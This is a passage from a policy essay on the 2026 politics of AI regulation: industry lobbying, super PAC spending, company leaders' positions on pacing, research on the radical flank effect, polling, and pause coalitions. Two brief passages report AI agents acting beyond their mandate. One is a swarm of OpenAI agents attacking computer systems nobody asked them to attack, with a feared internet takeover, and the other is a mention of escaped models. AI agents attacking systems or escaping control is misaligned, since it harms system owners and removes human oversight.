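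Another possible explanation is liability. The amended RAISE Act's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that size, but a lawsuit over a catastrophe might bankrupt it. AnIntent's blog post *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* notes that OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, which would have limited AI companies' liability for catastrophic harm. The post concludes that audits are a cost, while liability threatens a company's existence. If fear of liability drives the companies, their resistance depends less on how strict a bill is overall than on one or two clauses, and advocates could gain a lot by learning which ones.

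Companies may also oppose a law because its requirements are unclear. Hochul complained in her signing memo that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Illinois, a representative of the trade group TechNet told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Opponents often call a law vague when they simply don't want it, but where the complaint is sincere, clearer drafting can reduce resistance without making the rule milder. A limit on computing power is easier to understand than a duty to take reasonable care, though that would do little to make most companies accept a pause.

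Companies might also fight an audit law harder than a pause, even if they fear the pause far more, because the pause is less likely to pass. Suppose an audit law would cost a company 1% of its value and has a 60% chance of passing, while a pause would cost half its value but has a 1% chance. The expected losses are 0.6% and 0.5%, so the company should spend slightly more against the audit law. If the pause's chance rose to 10%, its expected loss would be 5%, more than eight times that of the audit law. Weak opposition to a pause that is unlikely to pass is therefore poor evidence of how hard companies would fight it if its chances improved.

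### What the industry's money bought in 2026

The industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It consists of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also large donors, but the network's positions can differ from OpenAI's official ones.

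A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reported that the network's founders included safety activists and that they planned to start by raising about $50 million. Amodei gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

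Leading the Future chose Bores as its first named target, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. He was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, by Stan's account, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

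Leading the Future had spent nearly as much on one primary as Alexander's 1% would cost on a billion-dollar training run, all to defeat Bores, who wrote a transparency and audit law. That is consistent with industry fighting milder rules as hard as a pause. But such super PACs work by making an example of a few candidates to deter other politicians, a model that Sledge traces to the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. A lawmaker whose bill had passed was a more useful example than one whose pause bill was not advancing. Bores thought the attack had backfired in one respect, because it "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

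After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Stan reports that Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. Stan also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

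White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of them. Her figures combine the two industries. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, so a bad night for Republicans explains some of these defeats. The results suggest that lawmakers have less to fear from this money than its size implies, but they don't show that voters punished candidates for opposing AI rules.

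For someone choosing what to ask for, the existence of two networks matters more than the score. A candidate who supports audits can expect Leading the Future to spend against them and perhaps Public First to spend for them. In Manhattan, the money supporting such a candidate was almost twice the money opposing them. A candidate who supports a pause would probably face Leading the Future without Public First's help, since Public First's best-known backer thinks a pause is undesirable. Even if Leading the Future fought every rule equally hard, stricter demands would meet more resistance because part of the industry would change sides.

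### The split over slowing down

By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This resembles the ban on risky releases that California and New York had failed to enact, except that the government would decide what to block. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that political institutions moved far too slowly for the technology.

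He went further on September 12, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that everyone could die if AI companies did not slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

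1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

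Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Now he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman took a similar position. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). An OpenAI policy statement from the same month supported international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop." Altman also called for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought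 the direction was correct. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could slow down on its own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers train on, said, "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations." President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering," according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

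The split follows commercial interests only loosely. Huang's position is easy to predict, because a chipmaker loses sales if its customers train less. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had a lot to lose. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait while it worked on safety.

Part of the explanation may be that a company cares about its position relative to its rivals as well as its own costs. A small burden on one developer alone can drive its customers to competitors, while a much larger burden that slows every developer equally keeps the leader ahead. Such a company could sensibly oppose a weak state law and support a strict national one. Curves based on stringency alone leave out this effect, which also lets advocates use a rule's coverage as a bargaining tool. It also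 suggests that a partial pause, which leaves some competitors free, could provoke more resistance from the companies it binds than a wider halt would.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of such alliances in 1983. Baptists in the American South had moral reasons for wanting the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because they sold the most when the legal shops were closed. The two groups did not need to meet. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' arguments in public and accept the bootleggers' money in private, and a law with both kinds of support was hard to defeat.

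The bootleggers may also decide what form the law takes. Yandle pointed to American rules on air pollution in the 1970s. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulfur coal in the East wanted to keep their customers. The government required new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal from the West, so the plants had much less reason to switch to it. A simple limit on emissions might have cleaned the air more cheaply.

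Critics of Amodei cast him as the bootlegger and sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his plan to a drug company designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. Critics argue that letting the government block models that fail safety tests would shut out open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's. Amodei has replied that the view that regulation always means capture by big companies is "an overly simplified picture of the world", and that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a constraint on corporate power.

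The state laws do not look much like an attempt to crush small rivals. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which includes Anthropic but excludes most startups. New York's original test was how much a developer spent on computing power. City & State noted that this would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue, and more Chinese companies. Hochul's rewrite removed that test, which a company trying to burden newcomers would have wanted to keep.

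A slowdown offers the leading companies more. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." Whether the leaders keep their advantage depends on the rule. If a government bans training models above a fixed level, competitors can catch up while the leader is held there. If it limits how fast each company may improve its models, the companies keep their relative positions. Pause campaigners have no reason to care which company is ahead, so they can accept either rule, but Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to prefer the limit on speed. When leading developers support that limit but resist a fixed ceiling, commercial self-interest is at least a plausible part of the explanation.

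The companies' support is still useful. SB 315 passed almost unanimously with OpenAI and Anthropic in favor, and a lawmaker who wants to require audits can now quote the heads of the companies that would have to pay for them. The danger is that people will judge whether a rule is reasonable by whether a company endorses it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after lobbying over its contents, and safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Those who want more regulation than the companies do can use the companies' support for the clauses they agree on and continue to campaign openly for the ones the companies would leave out.

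Lawmakers also have leverage because AI companies may need their help to pause together. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade together, might stop the companies from agreeing to a pause. Amodei likewise concedes that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. Congress could grant an exemption on condition that the companies accept independent audits, publish the terms of their agreement and let a regulator decide when it ends. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown would have good reason to accept, so campaigners could judge a company's sincerity better from its response to the offer than from another essay.

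## What studies show about radical demands and moderate allies

In 2024 Trevor Levin asked for systematic evidence on whether radical demands backfire. Hardly any existed for AI, but sociologists and psychologists had studied the same question in other movements for decades. In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" to describe revolutionary women's groups. Next to them, other feminists "could appear respectable." The sociologist Herbert Haines later named the radical flank effect and tried to measure it.

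### Money for civil rights groups

*Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (Haines, 1984) examines money from outside donors to test a common belief that militant Black activists had cost the moderate civil rights groups white support. The moderate groups should have lost income if donors blamed the whole movement for its militants, and gained income if donors wanted a safer alternative.

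*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews the book Haines based on this work. The book covers seven organizations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 onward, while SNCC and another radical group lost money after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' funding.

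The data are poor, since Haines had only an estimate or nothing at all for 46% of the income figures. Donors may also have given more because the movement was constantly in the news, and some groups may have turned radical because the moderates were already attracting the attention and the money.

Haines also counted laws, which is closer to what AI advocates want to know. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual methods. Both laws met long-standing demands of moderate groups. A pause campaigner would hope that radical pressure could similarly help pass an AI audit law, but a single crisis with many causes can't show how much radicals contributed to the laws that followed.

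It is also unclear whether the radical groups' demands or their methods would have mattered. In the early 1960s, SNCC and the moderate groups wanted much the same things and differed mainly in their methods. PauseAI, by contrast, makes a much stricter demand than the moderate AI policy groups but pursues it lawfully.

### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested radical demands and radical tactics separately. In their first experiment, 1,116 American adults read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. Its tactics also varied between peaceful marches and blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second,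 moderate group and rated their support for it.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| Tactics and agenda of the first group | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
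|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would raise support from 50% to about 56%. People saw the moderates as less radical when compared with the radical group, and identified with them more. A radical agenda had no reliable effect on support for the moderates.

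The row most relevant to the dispute over a pause is the one with moderate tactics and a radical agenda. Support for the moderates is slightly higher there than when the first group was moderate in every way, but with about 280 people per version in one experiment and 410 in the other, chance could easily explain the difference. These results give no good reason to think that a lawful campaign for a pause helps or hurts groups that ask for audits, but they also can't rule out a benefit as large as the one from radical tactics.

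The radical agenda did reduce support for the group that held it. Support for the first animal rights group averaged 2.53 when its agenda was radical and 4.46 when it was moderate, a gap about twice as large as the one caused by radical tactics. If AI is similar, demanding a pause would reduce support for the pause campaigners but not for their moderate allies.

But a group that wants AI audits could become more popular without making an audit law more popular. Simpson and colleagues also asked about support for broader aims, such as eating less meat. Radical tactics did not reduce support for these aims, but in the animal experiment they did not increase it either.

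The experiments also made the two groups easy to contrast, because people read about both within a few minutes. A voter might hear about a pause in March and an audit bill in June, and could confuse the two by then. Nobody in the experiments tried to convince people that the two groups were one, as a lobbyist would. Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents succeeded in doing so. Anton Leicht has the same worry about AI safety groups that share funders.

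### Climate protest

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53% within two weeks. The more aware people became of Just Stop Oil, the more they tended to support Friends of the Earth.

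This study complements the experiments because it examined a real protest. It had no comparison group, so other climate news in those two weeks might explain some of the change. The protest is also nearly the reverse of the AI case, because Just Stop Oil used very unpopular tactics to demand that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects, and the Labour Party adopted a similar policy the following year.

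The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such benefit. It used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, nearly three times as many people as Simpson's two experiments combined. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the loss was greater when the protest was more extreme. Support for a more moderate climate group did not increase.

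Dasch, Bellm and colleagues reported mixed results from two smaller experiments in *The Radical Flank*. In the experiment about a British dispute over sustainable food at a university (485 participants), a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the experiment about an American dispute over fracking (455 participants), its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals themselves. People who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

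In six experiments reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest actions, such as blocking highways, reduced support for the movement behind them. In five of the six, the actions also reduced support for the movement's cause. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Feinberg and Willer, with a third researcher, later found that moderates could benefit. The findings are compatible, because a protest can make people dislike its organizers and think better of a milder group. The effect on the cause is still disputed. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists but showed no sign of reducing support for climate action.

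Most of the harm in these studies came from tactics that pause campaigners avoid, but campaigners can't control everyone who shares their cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist described as a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. If such incidents became common, the public might associate the demand for a pause with the tactics of a few people who make it.

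Violence doesn't seem to help moderates. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied 106 mostly nonviolent mass campaigns between 1900 and 2006, many of them against dictatorships. Campaigns with an armed group fighting for the same cause did not succeed more often than the others. They drew fewer participants, and lower participation was associated with a lower chance of success. Bringing down a government is very different from passing an audit law, but the study gives AI safety groups no reason to welcome a violent wing.

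### A strict demand pursued mostly by lawful means

The campaign to make universities sell their shares in fossil fuel companies is a better comparison with a pause. Bill McKibben and his group 350.org asked for something most universities considered extreme, and campaigned mainly through petitions, speeches and student protests. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) used software to analyze about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. Divestment itself made limited progress, but they found that as it entered the debate, milder ideas that had been marginal in American politics, such as a carbon tax, received more attention and became more respectable.

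This is close to what Holly Elmore hopes a pause campaign will do for licensing. The study can't rule out that carbon taxes would have received more attention anyway, since world leaders were preparing for the Paris climate conference in the same years. Congress has never passed a carbon tax, so the campaign may have changed what newspapers treated as reasonable without changing enough votes. AI advocates who measure success by press coverage could likewise overestimate their progress toward legislation.

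A carbon tax is a separate policy from divestment, not a weaker version of it. Congress decides on the tax and university trustees decide on divestment, so a lawmaker could support the tax without seeming to give in to the students calling for divestment. Congress would decide on both an AI audit law and an AI pause, and advocates often argue for them by citing the same danger, so they are harder to treat as separate policies.

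### Asking for too much first

Advocates sometimes justify a radical demand as a bargaining tactic in which they ask for something huge, accept the refusal, and then ask for what they really want. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 by asking students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on one trip to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who received only the zoo request.

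The effect has held up reasonably well. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany in 2021 and found the same effect. But when Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe (2012) combined 35 years of studies, they found that people who had refused a large request were more likely to agree to a small one, but not reliably more likely to carry it out. Similarly, a lawmaker might agree in a meeting that audits sound sensible but not vote for them.

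Cialdini's second experiment weakens the comparison more. When a different person made the smaller request, only about 10% of students agreed, compared with 32% of those who had heard no earlier request. Each group had only about 20 students, so the exact figures mean little. But the result fits Cialdini's explanation that people feel they should match a concession, because a second person who asks for less has not conceded anything.

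This is a problem if PauseAI demands a pause and a separate, moderate group then asks for audits. The technique fits a single group that asks for a pause and settles for audits in the same meeting. That group would risk looking absurd to the busy aides Levin describes, and a committed pause campaigner could hardly present audits as an acceptable substitute.

Lawmakers also have far more time to think. They can wait for months, talk to the other side's lobbyists and consider the next election, while a student answers on the spot, alone, and gives up an afternoon at most. The technique works less well when time passes between the two requests.

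### What voters say about a pause

Polls are more relevant to this dispute because they are about AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls one option a ban, but that option was a pause, because it would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe.

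| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Pause or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a pause | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Most voters therefore prefer standards to a pause, and a pause to doing nothing. The hypothetical legislator in Romer and Rosenthal's model has the same preferences. If lawmakers block every milder rule, they leave the public to choose between a pause and doing nothing, which is the choice where a pause does best.

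The poll also gives some support to the fear that milder rules would replace a pause. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57% of voters chose to ban the data center. When the alternative included safety standards and help for displaced workers, only 38% did. Offering these protections reduced support for a ban by a third, though the drop may be partly due to the help for workers rather than the safety standards.

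Forced choices like these can hide support for both policies. A voter might favor audits this year and a pause if the audits find something frightening, but the questions gave no way to say so. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) avoided this problem by asking people to rate statements about slowing AI down separately from statements about banning advanced AI, on seven-point scales. The AI Policy Institute's own poll shows how much the wording matters. Only 21% preferred a pause to standards, yet 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Many respondents probably saw no conflict between these answers, because the standards in the poll included preventing AI from evading human control.

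Support for a pause is much higher when a poll doesn't offer milder rules as an alternative. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted slow and heavily regulated development, according to *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

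Milder rules have broad support almost regardless of how pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of people supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which covered the same poll, noted that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

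Polling provides some evidence against a large backlash among voters. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by October, 66% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from the previous December. Only 12% wanted less. Calls for a pause became much louder over those ten months. The campaigns may still have lowered support for regulation, but by less than the summer's escaped models raised it.

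These polls also raise a doubt about how well the flank experiments apply to a pause. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate the relevant audience thinks a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics are. Few people in the animal rights experiment supported a group that wanted to end all use of animals. A pause has majority support in several polls, so many voters may not see it as radical. For them, the demand for a pause would do little to make an audit law look moderate or to discredit the law. Senators who call a moratorium idiocy are a different audience and may see a pause as very radical.

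### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about a pause changes support for milder AI rules. The closest experiments tested policy designs and warnings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in their purpose, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. In an experiment with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. In a Social Change Lab trial with 3,467 British adults, warnings about extinction did the least to move people to act of all the AI harms tested, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100.

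A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers would show everyone the same audit bill and randomly vary what they read before it:

1. nothing about a pause;
2. a news story about a separate group that is campaigning for a pause;
3. the same story, but with the bill's own backers also calling for a pause;
4. the story about a separate group, followed by an opponent's claim that the bill is a first step towards a pause;
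5. the story about a separate group, followed by a statement from the bill's backers that they oppose a pause.

If contrast matters most, support for the bill should be higher in the second version than in the first. If Levin is right about guilt by association, support should fall in the third version and perhaps the fourth. The fifth would show what moderates gain by publicly rejecting a pause. Some participants should see the bill a week after the story, to test whether any benefit lasts. Detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take about 800 people per version, or 4,000 in all, plus the delayed groups.

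### Voters and lawmakers

Nearly all the studies above measure what ordinary people think of activists, but Levin and Leicht are mainly worried about lawmakers and their staff, so even a perfect experiment on voters would miss much of the dispute. A member of Congress knows more than a voter about who funds whom, hears from the same groups year after year, and may care more about a committee chair's opinion than a poll. The experiment is also much harder to run in Congress, which has only 535 voting members. Even if all of them took part, split into two equal groups, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 standard deviations or more, well above the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found among the public. State legislatures are a more realistic place to try because they have more than 7,000 members in total.

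A few experiments have used politicians as participants. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians television news reports about a protest, varying details such as crowd size and whether the protesters agreed with each other. The reports changed how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. Large crowds and agreement among the protesters were the most persuasive features.

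By that measure, PauseAI's record turnout of about 300 people was unlikely to impress many legislators. The finding about unity poses a problem for moderates, because the experiments on voters suggest that they gain when people see them as separate from the radicals. Groups that want audits might win over voters by publicly rejecting a pause, but doing so could also make the movement look divided to lawmakers.

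## Who else would join a coalition for a pause, and what it would pass

Pause campaigners cannot yet gather a large crowd by themselves, but many more people are angry about AI for other reasons. They fear for their jobs or their children, their electricity bills have gone up, or they distrust the companies. A campaign that included them would be much bigger, but they would all have to agree on what to halt and when to let it resume.

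### What holds a coalition together

In the 1980s the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. A coalition, in their sense, is a group of people who share beliefs about an issue and coordinate what they do about it. It can include legislators, officials, researchers and journalists as well as campaigners. In a chapter written with Christopher Weible, Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, sorted their beliefs into three levels:

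- Deep core beliefs concern human nature, basic values such as liberty and equality, and the proper role of government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole field, such as California water policy. They include how serious a problem is, what causes it and whose welfare counts. These are also hard to change.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules or budget of one program. People give way on these most easily.

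Shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together, and allies who want the same thing for different reasons tend to split. In California, recreational and commercial fishers both opposed plans for marine protected areas, but they disagreed about what had caused the problem and formed two camps within the coalition. Opponents can also agree on details. Around Lake Tahoe, people who want to develop the land and people who want to preserve it might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

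Coalitions of convenience, whose members have different beliefs and goals, are "likely to be short-lived," according to *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025), a study of climate policy in nine countries. It found that people stick more closely to like-minded partners where a bare majority can govern than where institutions require broad agreement. The United States has some features of both systems, so the finding doesn't clearly predict what would happen in Congress. AI is also a new issue, and Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) point out that people's beliefs about new issues are not yet settled and that researchers know little about how coalitions form around them. Someone who joins a campaign because they worry about jobs might come to worry about extinction too, or the other way round.

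For now, the main groups worried about AI probably want different things out of a pause. The table is a rough guess at what each would ask for.

| Main worry | What a halt should stop | What might end the group's support |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Training of more capable models, in every country | Good evidence that developers can control such models |
| Jobs | The replacement of workers | Job protections or a share of the profits |
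| Children | Chatbots and image generators that harm minors | Age limits and the right to sue |
| Energy bills | New data centers | Companies paying for their own power |
| Power of technology companies | The growth of the largest companies | Higher taxes, breakups or public control |

A halt to training would do little for a parent worried about a chatbot already on the market. Only the first group needs a treaty. The last column matters most to opponents, who can try to break up the coalition by giving one group what it wants.

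### Blocking a law in 2025

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to use the Republican budget bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. People called this a moratorium, though it would have halted regulation and left AI development alone. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern the budget, so Cruz tied the ban to federal grants. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that this backfired, because opponents could warn that states with AI laws might lose their share of $42 billion in broadband funding.

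The opponents had little else in common. They included labor unions, faith groups, conservative commentators and more than 100 consumer and children's advocacy groups. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* also lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them.

Cruz nearly split them. He offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican critic, a five-year ban that would spare rules on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses, and she accepted. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that the deal fell apart after LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, and Steve Bannon reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. She withdrew the next day, and the Senate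 voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. According to the policy analyst Neil Chilson, the ban's opponents won only narrowly, and Republican leaders arranged a show of unity once they knew they had lost. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post that quotes Chilson, adds that hardly anyone in the fight spoke about catastrophic risk. The Republicans who decided the outcome talked about privacy, children, copyright and bias against conservatives. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the winning amendment with Blackburn, told Axios that she now hoped for a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI." She was a valuable ally against Cruz's ban, but that hope makes her unlikely to vote for a pause.

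This alliance could win without a shared plan because its members only had to reject the same text, not agree on which state laws were worth keeping or what Congress should do instead. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." A coalition that wants to pass a law must agree on its wording, and then usually needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

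The alliance outlasted its first fight. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that child-safety groups, Bannon's allies, AI safety advocates and Bernie Sanders defeated Republican leaders' second attempt at preemption later that year. But the alliance was still working to block a law rather than pass one.

Groups worried about extinction have a further reason for caution, because the allies who saved state AI laws in general might have given up the ones on extreme risks. Transformer guessed that the ban would have passed if it had covered only rules on those risks, like the ones in SB 1047. The guess can't be tested, but it fits Blackburn's conduct, since she was ready to make a deal as long as children and artists seemed safe.

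### Proposing one in 2026

The data-center bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026, did require a plan. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the densely packed or liquid-cooled equipment typical of AI. Building could resume only after Congress had passed laws that met these conditions and expressly ended the halt:

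- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure that they do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies create.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities.

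The bill would also ban the export of chips and other hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez dealt with the coalition's differences by giving almost every group its own condition for ending the halt and requiring that all of them be met. This makes it harder to split the coalition by satisfying one group, but it also makes the halt very hard to end, since a Congress that agreed on AI safety could still be arguing about union wages. The bill is at most a partial pause, because it doesn't limit training in existing data centers or improvements to algorithms. Its first condition for lifting the halt is a form of licensing. Sanders said the delay would give Congress time to debate guardrails, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). The pause in this bill is a means of getting milder regulation,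 much as it was for some signatories of the 2023 letter.

The idea had come from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, which called for a national halt in October 2025. The group found that most people dismissed the idea, but other groups joined within months. Leicht notes that the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, but when Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, her nine cosponsors were all Democrats. A month earlier, Deseret News' *Lawmakers want to ban AI data centers* (2026) had reported that the bill had little traction and had exposed divisions within the party. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services."

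Brad Carson, a moderate, still found a use for the bill. He runs Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards with Anthropic's money. Just after the White House proposed limited federal rules that would override state laws, Carson told reporters that if this failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." He was presenting Sanders as the harsher alternative, in line with the theory of the radical flank. There is no sign that the remark changed anybody's mind in the White House.

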